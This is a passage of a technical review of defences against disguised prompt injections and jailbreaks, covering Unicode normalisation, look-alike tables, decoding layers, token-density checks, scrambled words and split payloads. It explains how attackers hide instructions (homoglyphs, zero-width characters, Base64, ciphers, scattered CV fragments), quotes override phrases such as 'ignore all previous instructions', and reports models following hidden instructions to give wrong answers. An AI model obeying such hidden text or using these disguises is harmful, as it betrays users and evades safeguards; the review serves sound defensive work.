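Two strings are confusable if their skeletons are equal. For example, the Latin word "paypal" still has the same skeleton when two of its letters are replaced with Cyrillic look-alikes.

The method is for comparing strings, and the Unicode Consortium likens a skeleton to a hashcode, a value that a program computes for comparison and never displays. The conversion can misspell even plain English. The list replaces capital I with small l because they look alike in many fonts, so "Ignore" becomes "lgnore". A rule that searches skeletons for "Ignore" would then miss even an undisguised attack. A developer can fix this by converting the rule's keywords to skeletons as well. The same fix is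 not available for a trained classifier, because it learnt from ordinary English and now receives misspelt words.

paultendo also found 31 characters that NFKC and the look-alike list map to different letters or digits. One is the long s (ſ) of old printed books. NFKC turns "teſt" into "test", while the list turns it into "teft". The other 30 are decorative versions of I, 0 and 1. Running NFKC first avoids the conflict because it replaces these characters before the list is applied. Dropping every entry that NFKC makes unnecessary leaves about 600. paultendo uses these to reject suspicious user names and advises against rewriting text with them.

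Even so, many systems apply the list without NFKC, according to paultendo's *Confusable detection without NFKC*. The developer of a library that checks names in program code called the default list "extremely buggy" and needed at least 12 exceptions for Greek alone.

### Writing that needs these characters

A filter that treats every unusual character as an attack will do badly on much of the world's writing. In Persian, one six-letter word means "names of", but adding a zero-width non-joiner before the fifth letter changes the meaning to "a letter" (the kind sent by mail). In Sinhala, the first word of "Sri Lanka" looks wrong without a zero-width joiner. Thai and Khmer do not put visible spaces between words, and zero-width spaces can mark where a line may break. Many emoji are made of simpler emoji connected by joiners, so deleting the joiners splits them apart.

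Look-alike tables cause similar damage to real Cyrillic text. The Russian word река ("river") has three letters that resemble Latin p, e and a. A short table may omit the fourth, к, and so turn the word into a mix of Cyrillic and Latin letters. Replacing look-alikes only in words that already mix scripts helps prevent this. The Unicode Consortium's test for such words gives each character the set of scripts it can belong to, with digits and punctuation counting as members of all. A word is mixed if no script is shared by all its characters. The test flags "Paypal" with two Cyrillic letters and leaves река unchanged, but it also misses some disguises, such as ѕсоре, five Cyrillic letters that look exactly like the English word "scope".

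The Unicode Consortium also specifies where joiners matter, such as between two letters that would otherwise connect. A filter could keep joiners there and delete them elsewhere.

A simpler way to limit the damage is to clean only the detector's copy. *Institutional Books* (2026) describes a similar approach to finding duplicate passages in a large collection of scanned books. Readers receive mildly cleaned text that keeps its accents, curly quotes and line breaks. A second copy, used only to find duplicates, goes through NFKC and loses its tabs and line breaks. A detector that works this way can still raise a false alarm on Persian or Russian text.

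### When models follow invisible text

An invisible instruction is dangerous only if the model acts on it. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) tested how often models do this. Each of 30 trivia questions carried a hidden instruction to give a wrong answer, and Graves counted how often a model gave only that answer. The instructions were written in tag characters or in a binary code of two zero-width characters. Some runs gave the model a tool for running Python code, and some also gave it hints in the system prompt, which ranged from naming the invisible characters to giving full decoding rules. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic produced 8,308 outputs.

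With neither tools nor hints, no model followed the hidden text more than 1.1% of the time. With tools alone, the rate ranged from 0 to 11%, depending on the model and the code. With both tools and hints, the most susceptible combinations reached 98–100%. The models used the tool to write short programs that decoded the characters. The table averages over all levels of hint, and its last two columns combine runs with and without tools.

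| Model | Without tools | With tools | Zero-width code | Tag characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 18.2% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 20.6% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

An attacker who controls only a web page or an email cannot add hints to the system prompt, so the runs without hints are the closest to an ordinary indirect injection. By that measure, the danger was small for a chatbot but larger for an agent that can run code, especially one that reads thousands of documents. Graves points out that an attacker who also writes the description of a tool the agent uses may be able to supply the hints. The counts could be somewhat low because outputs that gave both answers did not qualify.

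GPT-5.2 almost never followed instructions encoded in tag characters, while the two larger Claude models followed them more often than instructions in the zero-width code. The invisible characters that a detector most needs to translate therefore depend on the model it protects. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and their successors may behave differently.

When a stray character splits a word, the model only has to read past the character and has nothing to decode. Both guard models in the audit blocked most of the harmful prompts disguised this way.

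### Normalisation in a retrieval system

Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a collection of documents for passages relevant to a user's question and add them to the prompt. Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, built a test collection of 6,200 pages in the style of social media, with indirect prompt injections hidden in five ways. Four relied on the page's code, for instance to position text off the screen, and the fifth used zero-width characters. Guo and Wei measured attack success, the share of queries for which the model followed the planted instruction.

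The normalisation step applied NFKC and removed control characters. It reduced the success rate of zero-width attacks from 23.2% to 7.8% but hardly affected the other four kinds of attack, so the average across all five fell only from 24.9% to 21.3%. Cleaning the page code had a large effect on three of those four kinds and almost none on zero-width attacks. Combining normalisation, page-code cleaning and a requirement that every sentence of the answer cite a retrieved passage reduced the average to 4.7%.

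Without defences, the median query took 1,005 milliseconds. Normalisation added 5 milliseconds and cleaning the page code added 31. Using both slightly worsened the ranking of search results on harmless pages and reduced the share of questions the system could answer by about two percentage points.

This experiment had no detector. The program cleaned the pages before the model read them, so the results measure how normalisation affects attack success, not recall. The benefit may also depend on how the attacker uses the invisible characters. If the characters only split the words of a readable instruction, deleting them gives the model a clearer copy of that instruction, and something still has to recognise it as an attack.

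Guo and Wei present NFKC normalisation as a defence against homoglyphs, but it does not convert Cyrillic letters to Latin ones. They also found that 31% of the attacks that got past the defences used zero-width characters or look-alikes inside code blocks, where normalisation can miss them. In a further test on 2,350 real web pages, normalisation alone reduced attack success from 22.7% to 19.1%. When attackers adapted their wording, success was 28.9% without defences and 22.2% with normalisation.

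### Evidence from detectors of AI-written text

The most detailed measurements of individual normalisation steps come from a different task, detecting machine-written text, where a false alarm accuses a human author of using AI. These detectors look for statistical traces of machine writing rather than for instructions, so their error rates do not carry over to prompt injection. However, normalisation changes the characters in the same way in both tasks. Three studies from October 2026 measured its effects.

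Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, tested a classifier built on RoBERTa, a small language model. It flagged all the machine-written texts in their sample, but when homoglyphs replaced about 60 characters in each text, 41% went undetected. NFKC made no difference. A table of common look-alikes, applied before the tokeniser, cut the undetected share to 2%. The classifier was poor, since at its default threshold it also flagged 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts. The experiment therefore shows that the table reversed most of the homoglyphs' effect, but not how it affects legitimate text.

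*Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) measured that cost on nine detectors by comparing a table of 47 look-alike pairs with the full Unicode list, which has 1,861 entries that map to ordinary keyboard characters. The full list raised the false-positive rate on unaltered human text for four detectors, and the short table raised it for none. On one of the two collections of texts, the full list changed 15.3% of the unaltered documents, compared with 2.8% for the short table. Shill and Nandi attribute the problem to replacing many different characters with the same letter, such as when a capital I becomes a small l.

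The short table had an advantage on that collection because its 47 pairs cover the characters the attack used. It restored 99.3% of the substituted characters there, about as many as the full list. On the second collection, where the attack used other characters, it restored only 61.8%, while the full list restored 98.0%. A developer who doesn't know which look-alikes an attacker will choose has to weigh the full list's wider coverage against its false alarms. Checking the output of each table separately would catch more disguises but bring back those false alarms.

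Shill and Nandi also inserted zero-width characters into human writing, which most studies of evasion leave unaltered. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary human documents as machine-written, one detector flagged 98% of the human documents with zero-width characters and another flagged 62%. Two others flagged none of them, but also missed all the machine-written texts with the same characters. Deleting the characters brought the first detector's false-alarm rate back to 1%, so here normalisation reduced false alarms as well as misses.

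The third study, *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the training data should be normalised too. It trained one classifier on raw text and another on normalised text, and evaluated each on both forms. Most of the disguised examples came from a collection that holds several altered copies of each document. Normalisation made many of these copies identical to the originals, so they were removed as duplicates. In a sample of 1,892 texts, 1,223 remained, a loss of 35.4%. The normalised training data no longer contained examples of homoglyphs and zero-width characters.

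| Training text | Text checked | Machine-written texts detected, at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised | Raw | 79.5% |
| Normalised | Normalised | 94.5% |
| Raw | Raw | 93.8% |
| Raw | Normalised | 96.6% |

The overall rates cover twelve kinds of text, most of which normalisation does not affect. The classifier trained on normalised text but given raw text detected only 11.05% of texts with homoglyphs and 1.12% of those with zero-width characters. Training on raw text raised these rates to 85.78% and 73.80%. Normalising the checked text as well brought both to 96.98%, the same as for unaltered text.

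The comparison of training data is less certain than the comparison of checked text. Each figure comes from a single training run, and three runs of one configuration differed by as much as 10.68 percentage points, so the gap between 94.5% and 96.6% may be chance. The fall to 79.5% is too large to dismiss as chance. It suggests a risk in training a prompt injection detector on cleaned text and then adding a raw view, because the detector would not have been trained on the disguises that the raw view contains.

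On two further collections without Unicode disguises, Mady and colleagues got the same results from raw and normalised text to four decimal places, so normalisation had almost no effect on their classifier's accuracy in English. They did not test other languages, and their pipeline deletes every joiner and combining mark, which would alter ordinary Persian and Hindi text.

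## DecipherGuard: decoding the input before classifying it

Unicode normalisation does not change a Base64 string, because the string already consists of ordinary letters and digits. A program has to decode the string before classification, because guard models such as the two that Zhang and colleagues audited probably cannot decode it themselves. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) put a decoder in front of Llama Guard 3 and called the system *DecipherGuard*. They developed it with Transurban, a toll-road operator that uses a language model to answer customers' questions. DecipherGuard is a jailbreak filter, so its results measure how well it detects harmful requests rather than prompt injections.

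DecipherGuard's decoding layer tries to turn the prompt into plain English. Llama Guard 3, which Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on jailbreaks, then classifies the result.

### The decoding algorithm

The layer handles Base64, Zulu and the Caesar cipher. Zulu is on the list because attackers sometimes translate requests into languages that are rare in a guard's training data. The layer works through the three in order:

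1. Try to decode the whole prompt as Base64. If this works, pass the decoded text to the guard and stop.
2. Otherwise, identify the language of the prompt. If it is Zulu, translate it into English with Google's translation service, pass on the translation and stop.
3. Otherwise, shift the letters along the alphabet, identify the language of each result, and pass on the result that is in English.

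The paper gives two different versions of step 3. In the written description, the program generates all 26 possible shifts and picks the result most like English. In the printed pseudocode, it stops at the first result that the language identifier labels as English. The pseudocode also overwrites the original prompt with each shifted text, so the shifts add up to totals of 0, 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 and so on. After pass n, counting from 0, the total is n(n + 1)/2, and only the remainder after division by 26 matters. If the loop runs to the end, it produces only 14 of the 26 shifts, twelve of them twice, and misses others such as 4 and 5.

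The faulty loop would still undo ROT13 and the traditional Caesar cipher, which uses a shift of three, so testing it on either would not reveal the mistake. The error may exist only in the printed version. Shifting a fresh copy of the prompt each time would fix the loop.

The pseudocode also has no rule for a prompt that never becomes English. A French prompt could fail all three steps and leave the guard with nothing to classify. Picking the most English-like result avoids this because it always gives the guard an input.

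Whichever step succeeds, the guard receives only the decoded text. DecipherGuard replaces the raw prompt with this text instead of applying the union rule, so a mistake in the decoding layer can hide an attack. For instance, if the language identifier failed to recognise a short English attack, the loop would go on to scramble it, and the guard would receive only the scrambled version.

### Results on encoded jailbreaks

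Yang and colleagues collected 1,879 harmful requests from four public datasets and rewrote each with ten jailbreak methods, producing 18,790 jailbreak prompts. Three of the methods use the encodings that the layer can reverse, five wrap the request in a template, such as a role-play, and two hide it in program code. The 2,000 safe prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions for training chatbots.

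On its own, Llama Guard 3 flagged 81.64% of the harmful requests in their original wording, but only 57.48% of the jailbreak prompts. The table compares its recall with DecipherGuard's.

| Jailbreak method | Llama Guard 3 alone | DecipherGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 2.55% | 98.74% |
| Caesar cipher | 4.84% | 84.91% |
| Zulu | 32.73% | 76.33% |
| All ten methods | 57.48% | 94.05% |

The paper's introduction gives the last figure as 92.09% instead. Decoding alone can't explain the Base64 result, because a perfect decoder would give the guard the original requests, and the guard flagged only 81.64% of those without fine-tuning.

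### Separating decoding from fine-tuning

An ablation measured the two parts separately. Yang and colleagues summarise each version with a score that combines recall and the false-positive rate (FPR):

score = √(recall × (1 − FPR)).

Rearranging this gives FPR = 1 − score²/recall, from which the last column of the table follows.

| Version | Recall on jailbreaks | Combined score | Implied false-positive rate |
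|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 alone | 57.65% | 75.88% | 0.1% |
| With decoding | 76.23% | 87.26% | 0.1% |
| With fine-tuning | 92.31% | 95.64% | 0.9% |
| With both | 94.05% | 96.44% | 1.1% |

Decoding alone added 18.58 percentage points of recall, and fine-tuning alone added 34.66. Together they added 36.40, only 1.74 more than fine-tuning alone, because they catch many of the same prompts.

The 18.58-point gain is close to the most that decoding could have achieved. Only three of the ten methods use encodings, so restoring every encoded prompt to its original request would have raised overall recall by about 20.5 points. Decoding caused almost no extra false alarms on these safe prompts.

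The result for fine-tuning alone is harder to interpret. That version caught 92.31% of prompts overall without decoding any, so it must have flagged at least 74% of the encoded ones, even if it caught every prompt from the seven other methods. It was trained on 940 jailbreaks from the same ten methods, all labelled unsafe, so it could have learnt that anything resembling Base64 is unsafe. The test would not reveal this, because Yang and colleagues encoded only the harmful requests. A harmless Base64 string or a harmless message in Zulu might well set off a false alarm.

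The test also used the same encodings the layer was built to reverse. Hexadecimal or Morse code would reach the guard undecoded. The gain of 18.6 points therefore applies when the developer has anticipated every encoding and three in ten attacks are encoded.

The decoding layer raised the median time per prompt by 11%, from 333 to 370.7 milliseconds. The letter shifts took 37 milliseconds because the program runs the language identifier after each one. Base64 decoding took 0.2 milliseconds and the Zulu step took 0.5. Fewer than one in ten of the prompts were in Zulu, so the median for that step probably doesn't include the time taken to call the translation service.

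### Choosing what to decode

A decoder has to avoid decoding text that was never encoded, such as the word "password", which happens to be valid Base64. Each character in the Base64 alphabet stands for a number from 0 to 63, and the first four letters decode as follows:

| Letter | p | a | s | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 41 | 26 | 44 | 44 |
| Six bits | 101001 | 011010 | 101100 | 101100 |

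These 24 bits regroup into the bytes 10100101, 10101011 and 00101100. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text as bytes, a byte that begins with 10 cannot start a character. The first byte begins with 10, so the result is not valid UTF-8 and the decoder should leave the word unchanged.

This check is not enough for short strings. The word "city" is also valid Base64, and it decodes to "r+r", which is valid UTF-8. A random byte has a 95 in 256 chance of being a printable ASCII character, so three random bytes are all printable about 5% of the time. For 18 bytes, the output of 24 Base64 characters, the chance is about 1 in 56 million. Words are not random strings, but the figures show why a minimum length helps so much.

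*Recursive language models for jailbreak detection* (2026) describes a detector that combines several such conditions. It decodes an input only if the input is long enough, a large enough share of its characters belong to the Base64 alphabet, and the decoding succeeds. The required share must be high because every English letter is in that alphabet. In "Please summarise this report", 25 of the 28 characters qualify, all except the spaces. Like DecipherGuard, this detector discards the original text after decoding it.

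Letter shifts have no validity check, because shifting any text produces more letters. The program can only compare the results with real language, which is unreliable when the text is short.

### Encoded fragments inside longer text

An indirect prompt injection usually takes up a small part of a document. DecipherGuard decodes whole prompts, so a Base64 string in the middle of an English paragraph would probably pass through its three steps unchanged.

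Ahmed and colleagues search inside the prompt instead. Their filter for harmful prompts uses regular expressions to find the encoded parts, decodes them and puts the word "DECODED" in front of the result. The prefix gives the classifier a sign that the text was hidden, which plain replacement would not. However, their published test for Base64 matches any four consecutive characters from the Base64 alphabet, including the word "this", so the decoded output needs strict checks.

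A detector can also look for text that a tokeniser splits in an unusual way, which doesn't require knowing the encoding. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) measures the average number of characters per token, which is lower for encoded text because tokenisers cut it into shorter pieces. In one example, GPT-4o's tokeniser split an English passage of 613 characters into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. It split the same passage in a Caesar cipher into 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

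Zychlinski and Kainan took about 20,000 English prompts and wrote each in Base64, binary, a Caesar cipher, reversed letters and leetspeak (which replaces letters with similar-looking digits and symbols). They flagged a text if its average number of characters per token fell below a threshold, which ranged from 2.69 to 2.92 across four tokenisers. Overall accuracy was 99.7–99.9%, and the method worked on texts as short as about three tokens. They appear to have chosen the thresholds on the same prompts, so accuracy on new data could be somewhat lower.

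The results for individual encodings allow a rough estimate of how often the method flags ordinary prompts, which accuracy alone does not show. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, accuracy was 99.6% for all four encodings other than reversed letters. These four tests share the same ordinary prompts, so the identical figures suggest that nearly all the errors were on those prompts. About half of the texts in each test were ordinary, so the false-positive rate would be about 0.8%.

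Zychlinski and Kainan propose blocking texts that fall below the threshold. A rate of 0.8% is high for blocking, eight times the 0.1% at which Jacob and colleagues evaluated their prompt injection detector. The rate matters much less if a low average only triggers a decoder, because a mistaken trigger uses only a little computing time. The average doesn't identify the encoding, so the program would still have to try each decoder in turn.

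The average no longer separated ordinary text from encoded text well in Chinese and Arabic. Zychlinski and Kainan add a second check with the tokeniser of GPT-2, an older English model, which often splits one Chinese character into several tokens. A three-character greeting, for example, becomes six tokens. The second check identifies text in such scripts so that a filter can exempt it from the threshold. Zychlinski and Kainan do not try to detect encoded Chinese or Arabic.

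To find a fragment, Zychlinski and Kainan slide a window of five tokens along the text and compute the average at each position. A document of 2,000 tokens has 1,996 windows, and web addresses, part numbers and program code probably cause false alarms in many of them. This is another reason to use the measure to decide when to decode the input rather than to classify it.

### Encodings inside encodings

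One round of decoding may not be enough. Encoding the word "Ignore" in Base64 twice produces U1dkdWIzSmw=, and a program that decodes this once gets SWdub3Jl, which still matches no rule. The remedy is to repeat:

1. Run the detector on the text.
2. Apply every decoder to the text and to any encoded fragments in it, and keep each plausible new result.
3. Treat each result as a new text and return to step 1.
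4. Stop when no decoder produces anything new, or when the program reaches a limit on depth, total size or time.

The detector has to check every level of decoding because the program can decode too far. If an attack in plain English contained the word "city", an overly permissive decoder might turn the word into "r+r" on the next round. The detector could still match the earlier version.

Repeated Base64 decoding always ends, because each round shortens the text by about a quarter. Repeated ROT13 decoding alternates between two texts, so the program must record the versions it has checked. Compressed data needs a size limit, because a small compressed file can expand about a thousandfold. Some encodings take more computation to undo than a filter has available. If the program reaches a limit while encoded text remains, it should report this so that the detector doesn't treat the unchecked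 text as safe.

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* recommends the same procedure for its prompt injection scanner, which missed instructions written in Base64 or percent codes. The scanner caught instructions written in HTML's numeric character codes and partly caught those split across several fields of a product listing. The paper did not test nested encodings, such as compressed data inside Base64, so its proposal to decode repeatedly is untested. A stress test of 50 harmless texts, including developer documentation and shop policies, produced six false alarms, and scanning every decoded level could produce more.

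*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026), a study of AI agents, also recommends recursive decoding before an agent accepts a task, because the agent's model often recovers the meaning of encoded instructions that a keyword filter has let through.

The system in *CASHEWS* (2026), which looks for malicious software packages rather than prompt injections, decodes source code in a loop before a language model scores it. The decoder stopped too early on one package, which contained a compressed program inside a Base64 string. Decoding the Base64 gave compressed bytes rather than readable code, so the loop skipped the string, and a later step shortened it. The model's maliciousness score still rose from 0.3 to 0.9 once most of the string was gone, probably because the remaining code, which ran the hidden program, was suspicious enough by itself. A decoder should not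 reject every output that isn't text, and can first check whether the bytes begin with the signature of a known compression format.

### Harmless encoded text

Encoded text is often harmless, so a detector needs harmless encoded examples as well as attacks. In *SingGuard-NSFA*, Ant Group's SingGuard Team (2026) included such examples in the training data for a family of guard models that detect prompt injections and other threats to AI agents. The team gave 74 language models definitions of various attacks and asked each to write pairs of texts, an attack and a harmless one with similar surface features. A separate model then labelled every text, and the team discarded those on which the labels disagreed.

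| Encoding | Attack | Harmless counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | Asks the model to decode and execute a string that means "ignore all previous instructions" | Asks the model to decode and display a string that means "Hello World" |
| Percent codes | Asks for the steps of an SQL injection attack, with "SQL" in percent codes | Asks why web addresses write a space as %20 |

With such pairs, a guard can't succeed by treating all encoded text as an attack, which DecipherGuard's fine-tuned guard could do. But the hidden message and the request both change in the Base64 pair, so a guard could learn to react to "execute" and ignore the string. Pairs that changed only one of these at a time, for example by asking the model to display the hidden attack, would prevent this.

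That last request may be innocent, since a security analyst might want to know what a suspicious string contains. A detector given only the decoded words, "ignore all previous instructions", would raise a false alarm. This is another reason to add the decoded text to the original input instead of replacing it.

On the team's own benchmark of 63,431 user inputs, the largest model detected 98.64% of attacks (recall), and 95.32% of the inputs it flagged were attacks (precision). Given the benchmark's mix of attacks and harmless inputs, this implies a false-positive rate of about 4.2%. The benchmark covers 160 kinds of threat, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the model handles encoded text. The harmless inputs are also deliberately hard to classify.

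### Training a guard on disguised text

A developer can also train the guard on disguised examples instead of decoding the input. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) trained a small guard this way to detect prompt injections, jailbreaks and harmful requests in Russian and English. They applied eight disguises to harmful and harmless texts, and the guard has no decoding or normalisation step. On a reserved set of 156 Russian attacks, it caught all 22 prompt injections and 108 of 120 jailbreaks.

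One disguise imitates the common mistake of typing Russian with the keyboard set to English. It is a fixed substitution cipher in which each Cyrillic letter becomes the character on the same key, so привет ("hello") comes out as "ghbdtn". When Oblakov and colleagues removed these examples from the training data of an early version of the guard, the share of harmful requests in this form that it missed rose from 35.7% to 62.6%, even though it was still trained on the other disguises.

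Even a small difference in the mapping may matter. In another early version, six of the 33 Russian letters were mapped differently in the training and test data, and the guard missed 67.5% of the harmful requests typed in the wrong layout. After Oblakov and colleagues made the mappings match and rebalanced the training data, the final version missed 12.5%. The versions differed in other ways too, so fixing the mismatch may not account for the whole improvement.

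Oblakov and colleagues also disguised harmless prompts, so they could measure the false alarms that DecipherGuard's test left out. The guard they tested flagged 5.3% of about 450 harmless prompts in their original form and 26.2% when they were typed in the wrong keyboard layout. Random capital letters raised the rate to 19.3%. Further training reduced the rate for the wrong layout to 22.2%, but the share of disguised harmful requests that the guard missed rose from 9.7% to 11.6%, and the researchers rejected the change. None of their experiments reduced both kinds of error. All used a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and a larger one might do better.

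A decoder seems the better choice for a fixed mapping such as a keyboard layout. A short table would restore nearly all the original letters, and the guard's error rates should then return to roughly those for undisguised text. The guard's highest miss rate, 30.7%, was on harmful requests rewritten in informal language, which was not in its training data. A decoder would not have helped there, because no table can reverse that rewriting.

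## Reordered and split text: restoring it by rule, by chunking and by rewriting

A table can undo a wrong keyboard layout because each character always becomes the same other character. A program can also restore reversed text exactly, because reversal follows a known rule, but a random shuffle leaves no rule to apply backwards. If an attacker splits a payload across several places, the detector also has to find the pieces.

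### Reversals and shuffles

There are three simple ways to reverse a phrase.

| What changes | "Ignore previous instructions" becomes |
|---|---|
| Order of all characters | snoitcurtsni suoiverp erongI |
| Order of the words | instructions previous Ignore |
| Order of the letters in each word | erongI suoiverp snoitcurtsni |

Each reversal undoes itself, so a detector needs one extra view for each. Nested reversals need no further views, because any two applied in turn have the same effect as the third. Reversing a whole document exposes any reversed sentence within it, so the detector doesn't have to locate the sentence first, whereas it would have to locate a Base64 fragment. But this turns the surrounding text into gibberish, which may confuse a trained classifier.

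These views should start from the raw text. Unicode can store "née" as n, e, an accent and e. Reversing that sequence puts the accent after the wrong e. If NFKC then joins the two, a second reversal produces "neé".

Only some detectors need a view that restores word order. A rule that searches for single words matches them in any order, but a rule that searches for a phrase needs its words in sequence. Both guard models in the audit of nineteen encodings also blocked fewer harmful prompts when the word order was reversed.

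An unknown shuffle is much harder to undo. Eight distinct words have 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 40,320 possible orders. At 10 milliseconds per view, checking them all would take nearly seven minutes. The combined false-positive rate could also reach 4%, even if the rate for each view were only one in a million.

A detector can avoid the search by ignoring word order. For example, a rule could flag any sentence that contains "ignore", "previous" and "instructions" in any order, but it would also flag the harmless sentence "The previous instructions said to ignore the warning light". Shuffling also limits the attacker, because the model must still be able to interpret the instruction.

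### Matching scrambled words

Attackers can also shuffle the letters inside each word. People can often read such text if the first and last letters stay in place, an effect known as *typoglycemia*, and language models can often read it too. The middle letters of "instructions" can be arranged in 907,200 distinct ways, and shuffling the middle letters of each word in "ignore previous instructions" gives about 15.7 billion versions of the phrase.

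A detector can sort the letters of each word alphabetically and compare the results, which avoids trying these orders. "Ignore" and "igonre" both become "eginor". The detector can sort the whole word or leave the first and last letters in place.

| Word | Key with all letters sorted | Key with only the middle sorted |
|---|---|---|
| ignore | eginor | ignore |
| igonre | eginor | ignore |
| region | eginor | region |
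| listen | eilnst | leistn |
| silent | eilnst | seilnt |
| system | emssty | sestym |
| systme | emssty | smstye |

Sorting all the letters gives unrelated words the same key, as with "listen" and "silent". The match between "ignore" and "region" is worse for a prompt injection detector, because a rule that looks for their shared key, "eginor", would flag every text containing "region". Sorting only the inner letters separates these pairs, but it misses "systme", a scrambled "system" whose last letter has moved.

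Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, counted such collisions in the British National Corpus, a collection of roughly 100 million words of British English. Of about 1.09 million distinct words, 1.27% shared a key with another word when all letters were sorted, and 0.12% did when the outer letters stayed in place. Collisions affect a much larger share of the text because some of the colliding words, such as "who" and "how", are very common. Colliding words occurred about 36 million times with all letters sorted and about 2.5 million times with the outer letters in place.

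OWASP's *LLM Prompt Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* recommends the stricter version and includes code for it. The rule flags a word if it has the same first and last letters as one of six watch words, and the same middle letters in any order. The watch words are ignore, bypass, override, reveal, delete and system. The code doesn't check that the word differs from the watch word, so it also flags correct spellings, and the sample program would refuse a question about how to delete a file. Adding that check would fix the problem.

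The printed rule also misses two of the cheat sheet's own examples, "systme" and "delte". Because "delte" is missing a letter, no kind of sorting can match it to "delete". A rule that tolerates one missing, extra or changed letter, or one swapped pair, would catch both examples, but it would miss heavier scrambling and would confuse "revel" with "reveal". OWASP gives no detection or false-alarm rates for its rule.

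A program can restore scrambled words instead of flagging them, then pass the repaired text to a classifier. It looks up each unfamiliar word's key in a dictionary and, if several words share the key, uses the context to choose between them. Sperduti and Moreo tested this choice with BERT, a small language model, by hiding a word that shared its key with others and checking whether BERT rated the right candidate highest. It did so 96.58% of the time with the outer letters in place and 97.01% with all letters sorted. But the rest of each sentence was intact, so BERT would probably do worse if every word were scrambled.

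A developer could also train the classifier on sorted text, so that every scramble of a word becomes the same input. According to *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), researchers have built models that disregard the order of the middle letters since 2017. In one experiment, word representations learnt from text with sorted middle letters did almost as well as ordinary ones on 17 standard language tests, though none of these tested attack detection. The developer would also have to sort the text the classifier receives in use, because a mismatch between training and use can greatly reduce recall, as Mady and colleagues found with normalised text.

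### Normalisation and scrambled letters

Ordinary normalisation does not undo scrambling. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, measured its effect on harmful requests, a jailbreak task. They had 100 random variants of each of 100 requests, with scrambled letters, random capitals and some changed characters. They applied NFKC, lower-casing and whitespace collapse, then counted how many different variants remained:

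collapse rate = 1 − (distinct variants after) / (distinct variants before).

All 100 variants of each request remained distinct, so the collapse rate was zero. Three variants of the word "article" in the paper show why.

| Variant | After lower-casing | With the middle letters sorted too |
|---|---|---|
| ARLtCie | arltcie | acilrte |
| alRtiCe | alrtice | acilrte |
| aCLItRd | aclitrd | acilrtd |

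Lower-casing removes the random capitals but leaves three different words. Sorting the middle letters, which the researchers did not test, would make the first two identical. The third would still differ because the random noise changed its last letter from e to d.

Normalisation also did little to stop the attacks. The target model, Llama 3.1 8B, produced harmful content at least once in 100 tries for 89 of the 100 requests, with or without normalisation. On a single try, normalisation raised the success rate from 11.32% to 14.98%. According to the paper, this happened because the model also received the normalised text. Random capitals make a request harder for both the model and a filter to read, so removing them made the request clearer to the model. A detector that normalises only its own copy of the text avoids this side effect.

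The evidence for the increase is weak, however. The 95% intervals overlap (8.5–14.5% and 11.6–18.6%), and when a second program judged the same responses, normalisation reduced the measured success rate from 22.40% to 18.99%. The researchers trust the first judge more because the second often labels a response harmful merely for repeating the request.

### Payloads in several pieces

A payload can be split all the way down to single letters with spaces between them. One of OWASP's test attacks is written this way, and the rule OWASP prints misses it because the rule treats each letter as a separate word. Deleting every space restores the phrase, but it can also create words that nobody wrote. "Sign or email the form" becomes "signoremailtheform", which contains "ignore". A detector that checks text with the spaces removed should therefore look for whole phrases, which are much less likely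 to arise by accident.

An attacker can also split an instruction into sentences placed in different parts of a document. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey, describes a job applicant who scatters fragments of an instruction through the sections of a CV. Each fragment looks harmless, but a model that summarises the whole CV may combine them. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) extends this to attacks that place complementary pieces in separate inputs, which an AI agent may encounter together or in successive interactions. Detecting such attacks may require linking information across sources and keeping earlier context.

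The number of combinations soon becomes too large for a program to try them all. If an application retrieves 20 passages, there are 380 ways to join two of them in order and 6,840 ways to join three. Classifying all the passages together avoids this search, but the classifier must then recognise a few related sentences in a large amount of unrelated text.

Developers often cut long texts into chunks to make short attacks easier to find, but this can split an intact payload. If chunks are 1,200 characters long and don't overlap, a boundary would cut through a 120-character payload about 10% of the time. Chunks should therefore overlap. An overlap of 300 characters keeps any payload of up to 300 characters whole in at least one chunk and increases the number of chunks by about a third.

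When the pieces are far apart, overlap does not help, and the detector needs a further step that compares what it found in different chunks.

### RLM-JB: screening a text chunk by chunk

*Recursive language models for jailbreak detection*, by Doron Shavit, describes a jailbreak filter called RLM-JB that is meant to include this step. One language model, the root, directs the analysis, and others, the workers, examine the chunks:

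1. Standardise whitespace and separators.
2. Decode anything that looks like Base64, and keep both the original and the decoded text.
3. Cut the text into overlapping chunks.
4. Have a worker label each chunk as malicious or benign and list any suspicious signs.
5. Combine the signs. If one chunk tells the model to ignore its instructions and another contains the harmful request, the root should link them into one attack.

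The paper's appendix specifies a different system. In that version, the decoded text replaces the original, and the chunks do not overlap. A few rules run on the whole text, but otherwise the system checks each chunk separately and flags the input if any chunk is malicious. No step links chunks that look harmless separately, so this version could not reassemble a split payload.

When splitting a text by paragraph, the program in the appendix also discards paragraphs below a minimum length, although the paper states that the chunks cover the whole text. The program counts any worker's reply it cannot parse as "safe", which is risky if text in the chunk can influence the reply. False alarms also add up across chunks, as they do across views. If each chunk had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the system would flag 4.9% of harmless 50-chunk documents.

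Shavit tested the system on 400 attack prompts and 200 harmless ones, and compared it with GPT-5.2 used directly.

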